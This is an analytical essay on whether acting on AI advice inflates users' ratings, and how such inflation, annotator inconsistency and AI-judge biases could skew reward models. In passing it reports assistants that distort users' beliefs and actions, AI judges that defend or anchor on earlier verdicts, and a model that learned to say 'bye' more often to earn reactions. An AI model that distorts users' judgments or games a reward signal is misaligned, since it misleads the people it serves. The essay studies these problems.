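Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of them had a thumbs up. Language models classified each conversation based on the text before the rated message.

The models first checked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, which Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's suspicion of a government plot, tell him whether he is a good person, or script every message he sends to his partner. The models then checked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. The table compares each group's share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

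| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The last row seems to show that people rate being told what to do favorably, but less so once they have acted on it. Anthropic describes the result similarly in its summary of the research, writing that users "tend to rate them poorly when they appear to have taken actions". Rationalization should raise ratings after people act, so a real drop would be evidence against it. But that conclusion is unsafe because of how the models identified distorted actions.

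### Regret and gratitude in the definitions

A conversation counted as showing a distorted action only if the user had acted because of the AI and expressed regret, resentment or a feeling that the action didn't reflect their own judgment. The definition for value judgments had a similar requirement. The low ratings therefore came from people who had already said they were unhappy, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings are closer to hindsight ratings than to post-action ratings, because many users had already seen their message cause a quarrel or a rejection.

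The definition also excludes people who acted and were content, the group that matters most to the rationalization view. Suppose 1,000 people send an AI-drafted message. Of these, 900 are happy with it, and 90% of them press thumbs up. The other 100 regret it, and 30% of them press thumbs up. The thumbs-up rate for all senders is 84%, which is above the average for Claude. But only the 100 who regret it can count as having taken a distorted action, so an analyst would see a rate of 30%. Acting could have inflated the ratings of the other 900 without affecting that figure.

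A belief counted if it was false or unfounded and the user had acted on it or said that the conversation had strengthened it, even if he didn't regret it. The instructions to the model included the example of a user who thanks the assistant for opening his eyes. Someone who has just written that will probably press thumbs up, so the high ratings in this group also result partly from how the group was defined.

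Some of these users acted on their belief by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships, and most kept the belief even though the consequences included lost money and legal trouble. This fits rationalization, since someone who has left a partner over a theory has a strong reason to keep believing it. But users who don't know the theory is false have no reason to press thumbs down, whether or not they have acted. Many users had also asked for confirmation and built on it when they got it, so they probably liked the answers from the start. Comparing believers who had acted with equally convinced believers who hadn't would help separate these explanations, but the analysis grouped them together.

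The above-average ratings for conversations with only potential don't show an effect of acting either. Some of these users may have acted, but people often send a message and never return to the conversation to mention it. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, the models detected distorted actions in 0.018% and distorted beliefs in 0.048%, figures that Sharma and colleagues consider lower bounds. They found no distorted value judgments in that sample, so the low ratings for that group probably come from few cases.

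Timing may also explain part of the difference. The share of thumbs up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with potential became more common over roughly the same period. These conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users rated Claude more highly overall. Sharma and colleagues compared them with the average for the whole period, so the conversations could have scored above it even if users rated them no higher than others from the same month. The researchers did check the pattern by topic and found it consistent.

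As with product reviews, the people who left ratings may have had stronger opinions than most. Each thumbs up or down applies to the whole conversation, so a user who regrets sending a message might still press thumbs up because the assistant comforted him afterwards.

### Developers who felt faster

Comparing users' reports with a measured benefit avoids some of these problems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in a randomized trial of coding tools run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with the Claude models of the time.

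The developers' forecasts implied that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. Their estimates after the study implied 80 minutes, but it would actually have taken 119.

This is a large error, but it doesn't show that using AI made the developers overrate it, because they had been slightly more optimistic before they began. Defending their use of the tools could at most have slowed the correction of a mistake they had already made. They also had little information to correct it with, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each developer had to guess how long the work would have taken the other way. Work with AI may also seem quicker because it is less tiring. The developers were estimating the speed of a tool over a whole study, which is different from rating an answer.

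The slowdown finding is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning developers, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

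This selection effect can make honest users look biased. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 6% across the whole sample, while the developers reported a much larger one. If a developer's best experiences with AI were on tasks he never submitted, his estimate could be accurate for his work as a whole and still be far above the measured average. An analyst unaware of those tasks might attribute the difference to developers defending their tools.

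Reports can also differ because people are answering different questions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value AI helped them create and how much faster they worked. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be true, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but never have bothered to build it without AI. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey probably overrepresents people with a strong interest in AI tools.

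### Forecasts and experience on simple tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, measured people's errors about AI on much smaller tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or writing a thank-you message. In one of their three studies, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and about 1,000 people did the tasks, alone or with a chatbot. About 300 people did both.

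| Average time per task | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated their own speed almost correctly but expected AI to take half as long as it did. Writing the prompt alone took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take.

Nearly half of the forecasters never did the tasks, so they could not have been defending their own use of AI in the study. All the forecasters had first said whether they would rather work alone or with help, and they might have wanted their forecasts to match that preference. But when Yu and colleagues asked people to choose between working alone and using AI, people preferred AI for only 33% of tasks, so a wish to be consistent would more often have made them underestimate the benefit of AI than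 overestimate it.

Another study, by Yu and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether using AI raises people's opinion of it. They randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI for them. People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Afterwards, those who had started with AI also agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

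People were randomly assigned to start with or without AI, so selection can't explain these differences. The belief was mostly wrong, since people who chose AI for the later tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who didn't. The result resembles what the rationalization view predicts, but there are other possible explanations. Two rounds of practice may have made people faster with the chatbot, so that it actually slowed them down less than it did the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may simply have kept using the method they started with, which would have given them less chance to find out how fast they were without AI.

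The order of the questions adds another difficulty, because people gave their opinion after the later tasks, on which they chose freely whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI might therefore have been defending that choice rather than the AI use the researchers had required earlier. Starting with AI also had no significant effect on whether people thought AI saved effort. People defending their use of AI would probably say it saved both time and effort, so this result counts slightly against rationalization.

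People can also misjudge AI because they don't understand their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of hypothetical emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help to write. Their choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take, and urgency had no measurable effect. Yet on average they ranked urgency as the most important factor, only just ahead of effort. They had little to defend, since they didn't have to send any of the emails. A user may similarly be wrong about why he liked an answer, even when he isn't trying to justify what he did.

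### After personal advice

Studies of coding and arithmetic measure time, which matters little to a man writing to his brother. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) covers a situation closer to his. It reports a randomized trial in which 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population, talked to an AI model for 20 minutes. Among those who discussed health, career or relationships with GPT‑4o, 75% later reported following its advice.

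Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that immediately after the conversation, participants said how they felt and whether they intended to follow the advice. Two weeks later, they said whether they had followed it and how they felt. Even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, 60% said they had followed the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation, so a developer can't treat the 75% as evidence that the advice was worth following. The advice wasn't necessarily bad, since advice to see a dentist can be excellent without making anyone happier two weeks later.

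The 75% figure is also self-reported. People who have told researchers that they intend to follow some advice may later be reluctant to admit that they didn't, or may count a half-hearted attempt as following it. A wish to appear consistent could therefore affect whether people say they acted, as well as how they rate the advice. And because participants chose whether to follow the advice, comparing those who did with those who didn't would have the selection problem that sceptics describe.

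People's opinions of an assistant can also change as they keep using it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to an AI model on five consecutive days about relationship issues, including setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. For some participants, the model remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of a survey they had filled in, while for others it had no personal information. Repeated exposure affected how useful and competent people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than whether it had personal information about them.

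Participants may have tried the advice between sessions, but they may also have become used to the model's style or learned to ask better questions. Anyone who missed a day had to leave the study, which may have removed some of the people who found the model least useful. A researcher who asks for a rating, waits for people to act and asks again therefore needs a comparison group with the same exposure to the assistant. Otherwise, a change caused by familiarity could look like an effect of acting on the advice.

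### The missing experiment

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, came closest to separating the effect of advice from the effect of deciding. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing $3 with a stranger or choosing how much to invest in shares. Participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to one that flattered and agreed with them more, or decide without a chatbot. After deciding, they said how confident they were. Those who had used a chatbot then rated how useful and enjoyable the conversation had been.

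Some of these are clearly post-action ratings, since the investment, for example, would not pay out for a year. Talking to the ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence that they had decided well by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. The act of deciding can't by itself explain this increase, because people without a chatbot also made a decision. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

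The more flattering chatbot gave people more arguments for the option they already favoured, which should have made it easier to justify choosing it. Yet people rated that chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. In the Claude data, however, conversations in which the assistant might have validated users too readily had above-average ratings. This may be because many Claude users had asked for validation on matters they cared about, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had three-minute conversations about randomly assigned tasks. Claude users also chose whether to leave a rating, whereas everyone who used a chatbot in the experiment had to give one.

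The experiment doesn't show how acting on advice changes a rating, because nobody rated the conversation before deciding and the experiment didn't randomly assign people to follow the advice. None of the other studies randomly assigned people to act on an AI answer and then collected ratings before they knew the result. The claim that acting on an AI answer inflates its rating therefore hasn't been tested directly, and the case for it depends on experiments with other kinds of choices.

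Researchers could run such an experiment with people who want to complain to a company about a faulty product. An assistant would draft each complaint, and everyone would rate their draft after reading it. The researchers would then flip a coin for each person and ask them either to send the complaint immediately or to wait until the next day to decide. An hour later, before the company could reply, everyone would rate their draft again.

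The coin flip would control for selection by making the two groups similar in how much they liked their drafts at the start. Neither group would have received a reply, so outcome information would have almost no effect on the ratings. Both groups would have spent the same time with the assistant and given the same number of ratings, so familiarity and ordinary drift should affect them equally. If the ratings rose more in the group that sent the complaint, sending it would be the likely cause.

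Some people would ignore the request. Comparing those who actually sent the complaint with those who didn't would bring back the selection problem, so the researchers should compare everyone in the two groups as the coin flip assigned them. They could then estimate the effect of acting with a standard formula:

effect of acting = difference in average ratings / difference in the share who acted

Suppose 75% of the people asked to send the complaint do so within the hour, compared with 25% of those asked to wait. If the first group's average rating is 0.1 points higher, the estimated effect of sending it within the hour is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2 points, for the people whose behaviour depended on the request. The formula assumes that the request changes ratings only by making people act. Someone asked to send the complaint might take the request as a sign that the researchers think the draft is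 good, so the researchers should tell participants that a coin flip decided which request they got.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Enisman and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.40 for choosing. If acting has the same effect, the 50-point difference in compliance would reduce the observed difference between the groups to d = 0.20. Detecting that would require about 390 people per group, as in the proposed experiment on effort. With Izuma and Murayama's lower estimate of 0.26, it would require about 930 per group.

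Even if the study found no effect, people who decided for themselves to send a complaint might feel more need to defend it than people who sent one because researchers asked them to. Vaidis and colleagues found that freedom to refuse made almost no difference, but their participants were writing essays, not acting on advice. To test free choices, researchers could adapt the swapped-photograph experiment. Participants would choose between two drafts, and the researchers would sometimes show them the rejected one as if they had picked it, then ask for a rating before anyone sent anything.

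## Whether paid annotators and AI judges defend their choices

If acting on an answer makes people overrate it, a developer could try collecting ratings from people who don't act on it. An annotator who compares two drafts of the message to the brother won't send either of them. She earns the same fee whichever she picks, and a bad choice won't damage her relationships, so according to dissonance theory she has little to justify.

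A paid annotator still commits to a choice, and many of the experiments on choosing used people in much the same position. Participants who picked the more attractive of two photographs had nothing at stake, but their ratings still shifted. Self-perception doesn't require a stake either, so an annotator could come to like warm drafts because she picked one.

### After the click

Whether a shift in preference reaches the training data depends on what the annotator does after choosing. If she only clicks on the better draft, the developer receives her choice before she can start defending it. She may have leaned towards one draft while deciding, as Brownstein's bettors did, but any shift after the click can affect only her later comparisons.

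Many annotation tasks require more work after the annotator has chosen an answer. The OpenAI contractors whose work Cox described write critiques as well as ratings. Suppose a form has the annotator pick a draft, explain her choice and then score each draft for clarity. She has already argued for the draft she picked by the time she scores it. The students studied by Vaidis and colleagues moved towards the policy they argued for even when they had simply been told to write. An annotator who gives reasons because the form requires them might shift too, although she already agrees with what she is writing, so her view has less scope to change.

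Other tasks continue the conversation from the reply the annotator picked. If that reply misunderstood her, she has to use her next message to correct it. Continuing the conversation gives her a small stake in her choice, but it also shows her how well the reply worked, so a change in her opinion of it could come from rationalization or from what she learned. She never sees how the conversation would have gone after the other reply.

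### Swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the swapped-photograph experiment to annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants a single answer on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them why. For four of each person's choices, this was actually the answer they had rejected.

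Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none. Wu sorted the other explanations into three kinds, which the table shows alongside the objections.

| What participants wrote after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Recall: reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
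| Accepted: reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Generic: praise that could fit either answer | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by the brightness of Venus. The page then replaced it with the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Only about a fifth of the explanations were like this one, which is the clearest sort of invented justification. People in the Recall group may have written from memory without rereading the page. Some people probably noticed a swap but did not object, since nine people who had raised no objections later described the trick in a questionnaire.

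The experiment suggests that developers who use written reasons to check their labels could miss errors. Wu mentions a scoring error that lasted for months in UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. If a similar fault reversed annotators' choices, few annotators would object when shown the recorded choice and asked for reasons.

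Comparing their reasons with both answers might work better. In the experiment, 43.5% of the explanations gave a clue that something was wrong, because they either objected to the swap or fitted the original choice. The rest gave no such clue. Wu also sorted only explanations that followed a swap, so the experiment doesn't show how often people's reasons for an ordinary choice seem to fit the wrong answer. Without that rate, a developer can't tell how many false alarms this check would raise.

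The experiment doesn't show that annotators' choices are bad labels, because participants chose before the swap and a working annotation platform would record that original choice. Participants also didn't rate the answers again, so the results can't show whether they came to like the answer they defended. Wu expects they would, because Johansson and colleagues found such a change with faces. That is plausible, but annotators can check answers for mistakes, which they can't do with faces.

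Swaps were also easy to miss in this experiment because participants could see only one answer while writing, whereas professional platforms often keep both on the screen. Many of the pairs may have been close in quality too, making a swap harder to notice, since participants' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

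An annotator with no settled opinion of an answer may have little to defend. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, where the same person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

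The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases of inconsistent ratings as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion but gave one because someone asked. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one person gave the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The classification required a lot of interpretation. Because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

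A second dataset gives a better indication of how often people contradict themselves. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. In 29% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

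Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether leaving out inconsistent people would change the dataset's verdicts. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, compared with random selections of the same person's ratings. They simulated five-person panels that decided by majority vote whether each request was harmful. The verdict changed on 17 requests when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half.

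Those figures are about 11% and 7% of the dataset's 150 requests. The paper's headline figure for the effect of filtering is 18.6%, which may come from adding the two. The 11% better reflects what a developer would see after removing inconsistent annotators. Some of those changes would probably happen with any random half of the annotators, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline requests.

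The more consistent annotators also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were only random noise, it would not push the average in one direction. Removing inconsistent annotators would therefore make the labels stricter, but stricter labels aren't necessarily more accurate. The requests ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary within a topic. Someone who gives every request about privacy a 90 would count as more consistent than someone who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

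### Preferences that form during the question

Constructed preferences are a deeper problem for measuring rationalization. In the sum that describes a rating, q is the quality that readers would have reported before acting. But an annotator may have no view on whether warmth matters more than brevity until she has to choose on a form. If her choice helps to create her preference, there may be no earlier q for a developer to recover.

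Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one option over another but give the rejected option the higher numerical rating. Neither response is obviously the real preference. Annotators usually compare AI answers while users usually rate a single one, so the two groups could disagree even if nobody were defending a choice.

Bias has a narrower meaning on this view. In the swapped-photograph experiment, people's later choices depended on which photograph the experimenter had handed them. Being handed a photograph through sleight of hand isn't a good reason to prefer the face in it, even for someone who had no preference beforehand. Researchers can measure this kind of influence without knowing anyone's true preference, by randomly assigning what people believe they chose and comparing their later ratings. The comparison doesn't show which group's ratings are right.

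That makes it harder to justify a simple correction. Suppose that, in an experiment, choosing a draft raised its rating by 0.4 points. Subtracting 0.4 from every chosen draft would make sense if people had known what they wanted before they chose, but less sense if choosing had led them to think properly about the drafts for the first time.

Developers could reply that their methods already allow for uncertain preferences, because the Bradley–Terry formula works with probabilities and doesn't require anyone to be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for people with weak preferences. They argue that the formula fails when people have no preference, or when the wording of a question determines their answer, because the reward model would then learn the effect of the wording as if it were quality.

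The argument also applies more to judgments that are partly a matter of taste, such as whether a message to the brother should be warm or brief, because annotators may form those preferences while comparing drafts. It applies less to errors such as getting his name wrong, which make a draft worse whatever the annotator thinks.

### AI models that judge answers

Developers also use AI models instead of annotators to compare answers. An AI judge has no personal stake in the answers, but it learned from human writing, which contains many examples of people justifying their decisions. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues suggest in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* that models may have picked up choice-supportive bias this way.

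In one study, 19 AI models, all from 2024 or earlier, and 284 people with university backgrounds chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features, and then commented on the neutral ones. GPT‑4o scored the comments from −5 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). People's comments averaged 2.11 for the candidate they had chosen and −2.17 for the one they had rejected. Most of the models also described the chosen candidate's neutral features more favourably than the rejected candidate's, though many showed a smaller gap than people did.

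Chen and Risen's criticism of the free-choice experiment also applies here. Suppose one candidate likes to work alone. Someone who considers this a strength is more likely to choose that candidate and to speak well of working alone afterwards, even if choosing doesn't change their opinion. Assigning the features to candidates at random doesn't prevent this, because people and models saw the features before they chose.

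A small change to the prompt gave stronger evidence. When the researchers added the words "by you" to a prompt that described a candidate as having been chosen, the gap between the scores for the chosen and rejected candidates grew from 3.9 points to 5.8. A preference for particular features can't easily explain that increase, since the researchers assigned features at random in both versions.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked it for a final answer, with its first answer either visible or hidden. Hiding the first answer would be impossible with people, who remember what they have said. The second prompt could also include advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time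 when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

The trials without advice are the most relevant to rationalization, because Gemma received no new information about the city. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's average confidence in that answer was almost exactly right. When the answer was visible, its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, and it never changed its answer. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model.

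Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite error. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contradictory advice lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Wu likewise found that models often abandon their choices. Wu had fifteen models compare pairs of AI answers and explain their verdicts, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model changed its verdict 91.4% of the time. That figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error affected the test of the other two.

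The models were better at detecting a false statement about their choice. In a separate test, Wu calmly congratulated each model on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. They accepted it more often when their original verdict disagreed with the human label. Wu treats such disagreement as a sign of a weak preference.

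Unlike the annotators, the models could reread what they had written, so Wu repeated the test with first replies that gave a verdict but no reasons. Four models then accepted the false statement significantly more often, one accepted it less often, and six still spotted it almost every time. Only DeepSeek-R1 showed the jump from near zero to over 50% that the paper's abstract describes, rising from 1.5% to 51.7%.

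Writing reasons before a verdict may also make the verdict more stable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI judges were less consistent when they gave a verdict without first explaining it. But a written explanation isn't necessarily the real basis for a decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple attached true, false or meaningless labels to summaries without changing the text. The labels influenced both the judges' rankings and the reasons they gave, even though the labels contained no information about the summaries' quality.

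### Training a model to ignore its choice

In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models to try to remove the bias. Their method, Reasoning Dependency Generation, creates artificial decisions and questions about them. They used 2,000 examples to train the models to evaluate the same features in both chosen and rejected options, and another 500 to train them to answer from the listed facts.

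The models were given an evaluation test and a memory test. The evaluation test was like the one with candidates and neutral features. In the memory test, the model chose between options and then had to match features to them, although the original descriptions were still in the conversation. The table gives the results for GPT‑4o-mini.

| GPT‑4o-mini | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
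| Score for chosen option's neutral features | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| Score for rejected option's neutral features | −2.54 | −0.10 |
| Chosen options' good features matched correctly | 66% | 47% |
| Rejected options' good features matched correctly | 34% | 53% |

Across the four models, training reduced the bias by an average of 94.3% in the evaluation test and 81.5% in the memory test. Prompting was less reliable. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the bias by 88% in the evaluation test but roughly doubled the average bias in the memory test, mainly because one model became much more biased.

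The table also shows a limit of the method. Training spread GPT‑4o-mini's mistakes more evenly between chosen and rejected options, but the model matched about half of the good features correctly both before and after.

The test result may also overstate how much the models learned. Part of the training taught them to classify features as positive, negative or neutral, and the test questions were about neutral features. A model could do well by learning to describe neutral features neutrally, without learning to ignore its own choice. The researchers did not test whether the trained models became better at comparing AI answers, which is what a developer would need from a judge.

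### What changes when someone else rates the answer

Replacing users with paid annotators removes one kind of selection, because a platform chooses which answers an annotator sees and pays her to judge all of them, not just those she liked enough to act on. She also hasn't sent a message that she might want to defend. She has still made a smaller commitment by picking an answer, and nobody has measured how much that affects annotators' later ratings.

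The developer also loses information about outcomes. An annotator won't learn how the brother replied, and may not know enough about the quarrel to guess. She is as likely as a user to believe a false claim she can't check, but the user may later find out it was false.

A developer using an AI judge can start a new conversation for each comparison. The judge then can't see its earlier verdicts, which should prevent the overconfidence that Kumaran and colleagues measured. A developer can easily lose this protection when a judge reviews several versions of an answer and the software keeps its earlier scores in the prompt.

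Earlier scores can affect an AI judge even if the prompt doesn't present them as the judge's own. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told judges that an answer was a revision and gave them a low score supposedly from an earlier round, though it was actually random. Seven of the eight models marked the answers lower than they did without this information, by 0.71 points out of 5 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT‑4.1. In a separate classification task, a false earlier label turned about 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones. Neither warning the judges to ignore the earlier information nor asking them to reason step by step reduced the overall effect on their scores.

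The judges had no choice of their own to defend, so this looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Anchoring can lower the rating of a good answer as easily as it can raise the rating of a bad one.

A new conversation also can't remove a bias that the judge learned in training. Developers often check AI judges by how well they agree with people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if those people were responding to the wording of a question, a judge that agrees with them may have learned to do the same. Similarly, a judge trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who were defending what they had done may favour the answers those users favoured, even though it has never acted on an answer itself.

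## How inflated ratings change the trained model

Rationalization changes the trained model only if it raises the ratings of some kinds of answer more than others. If it raised every rating by the same amount, the answers would stay in the same order and the model would not be affected. Uneven increases could easily happen, because people act on some kinds of answer much more often than others.

### What the reward model learns

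Suppose everyone who reads an answer rates it. By then, a share p of them have acted on it but don't know the result, and acting has added b to their ratings. The average rating is:

average rating = q + b × p

Here q is the average rating that the same readers would have given before acting. If everyone rates, selection doesn't bias this average. People who act on an answer liked it more than most readers did, and people who don't act liked it less, so the two differences cancel. If only some readers rate, selection can bias the average, and p becomes the share of ratings that come from people who had acted.

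A reward model trained on these ratings learns to predict q + b × p from the text. It has no record of who acted, but it may learn that answers containing a ready-to-send message get high ratings. If the text didn't help predict whether people would act, the model would add the same average bonus to every answer.

Inflation that raises both answers' scores equally does no harm, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores. Differences in inflation between prompts also mostly cancel if training compares answers to the same prompt. For example, users probably act on recipes more often than on poems, but a recipe is then compared only with other recipes.

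If people act more often on better answers, and nothing except quality affects whether they act, an unequal bonus widens the rating gaps between good and bad answers without changing their order. The order can reverse only when something besides quality affects whether people act, such as how firmly the answer tells them what to do.

The size of b may also vary. Dissonance theory predicts a large b for decisions that people can't undo, but people may make such decisions less often. If 10% of readers act on an answer with b = 0.30, the answer gains 0.03. An answer with b = 0.05 gains the same amount if 60% of readers act on it.

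### An illustration with two answers

Suppose many people ask an assistant whether to write to an estranged relative. A hedged answer gives reasons for and against and asks what they hope will happen. A directive answer tells them to write today and provides the message. The numbers below are invented, and quality is the share of readers who would press thumbs up before acting.

| | Hedged answer | Directive answer |
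|---|---|---|
| Quality (q) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Share who act (p) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Bonus when b = 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.105 |
| Average rating | 0.63 | 0.655 |

The hedged answer is better, but the directive one gets the higher rating. The order reverses whenever b exceeds the quality difference divided by the difference in the share of people who act, and here that threshold is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10. If the hedged answer were better by 0.10, b would have to exceed 0.20. Rationalization is therefore most likely to reverse the order of answers that are close in quality but very different in how often people act on them.

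The effect on the assistant depends on how the developer uses the scores. In one method, best-of-N, the assistant writes N answers and the one with the highest score is kept. With only these two answers to choose from, a b of 0.09 would not change which one is kept, but a b of 0.11 would mean the directive answer is kept every time.

Reinforcement learning changes the assistant more gradually. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show that if an error raises one answer's score by Δr relative to another's, ideal training multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table applies their result to the illustration, using the average ratings as scores and assuming the starting model gives each answer half the time.

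| Share of hedged answers after training | No rationalization | b = 0.05 | b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty (λ = 0.05) | 73% | 62% | 38% |
| Weaker penalty (λ = 0.01) | 99% | 92% | 8% |

A b of 0.05 is too small to reverse the order, but it still makes the assistant give the directive answer more often. Once the order has reversed, a weaker penalty makes the result much worse, because the assistant follows the mistaken scores more closely.

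### Why more ratings don't help

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider whether distressing work changes what annotators prefer. They haven't shown that it does, but their argument about averaging also applies to inflated ratings. If a share f of the ratings shift by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, however many raters there are. This has the same form as b × p.

In the illustration, if a developer collected 100 ratings of each answer, the directive one would rank higher about 62% of the time. With 10,000 ratings of each, it would rank higher almost every time, so the developer would become more confident in the wrong ranking. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because acting on an answer moves their ratings in the same direction.

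Developers usually test a reward model on ratings held back from training. If those ratings come from the same users at the same point in time, they contain the same bonus. About 63% of the held-back ratings for the hedged answer and 65.5% for the directive one would be positive. A reward model that had learned the true qualities, 0.60 and 0.55, would predict these ratings less accurately than the biased model, and the developer might discard it.

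Meta's test of its reward model for Love reactions has this limitation. Han and colleagues compared the model's scores for ten versions of the assistant with the change in Love reactions when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, so the model could predict Love reactions, but this doesn't show that the reactions went to the best answers. Han and colleagues recommend using the scores only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

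### A habit of users that reached a model

The same project shows how a habit among users can change an assistant. Users often left a Love reaction as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Han and colleagues then trained two versions of the assistant partly on predicted Love reactions and compared them with a version trained without that reward.

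| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

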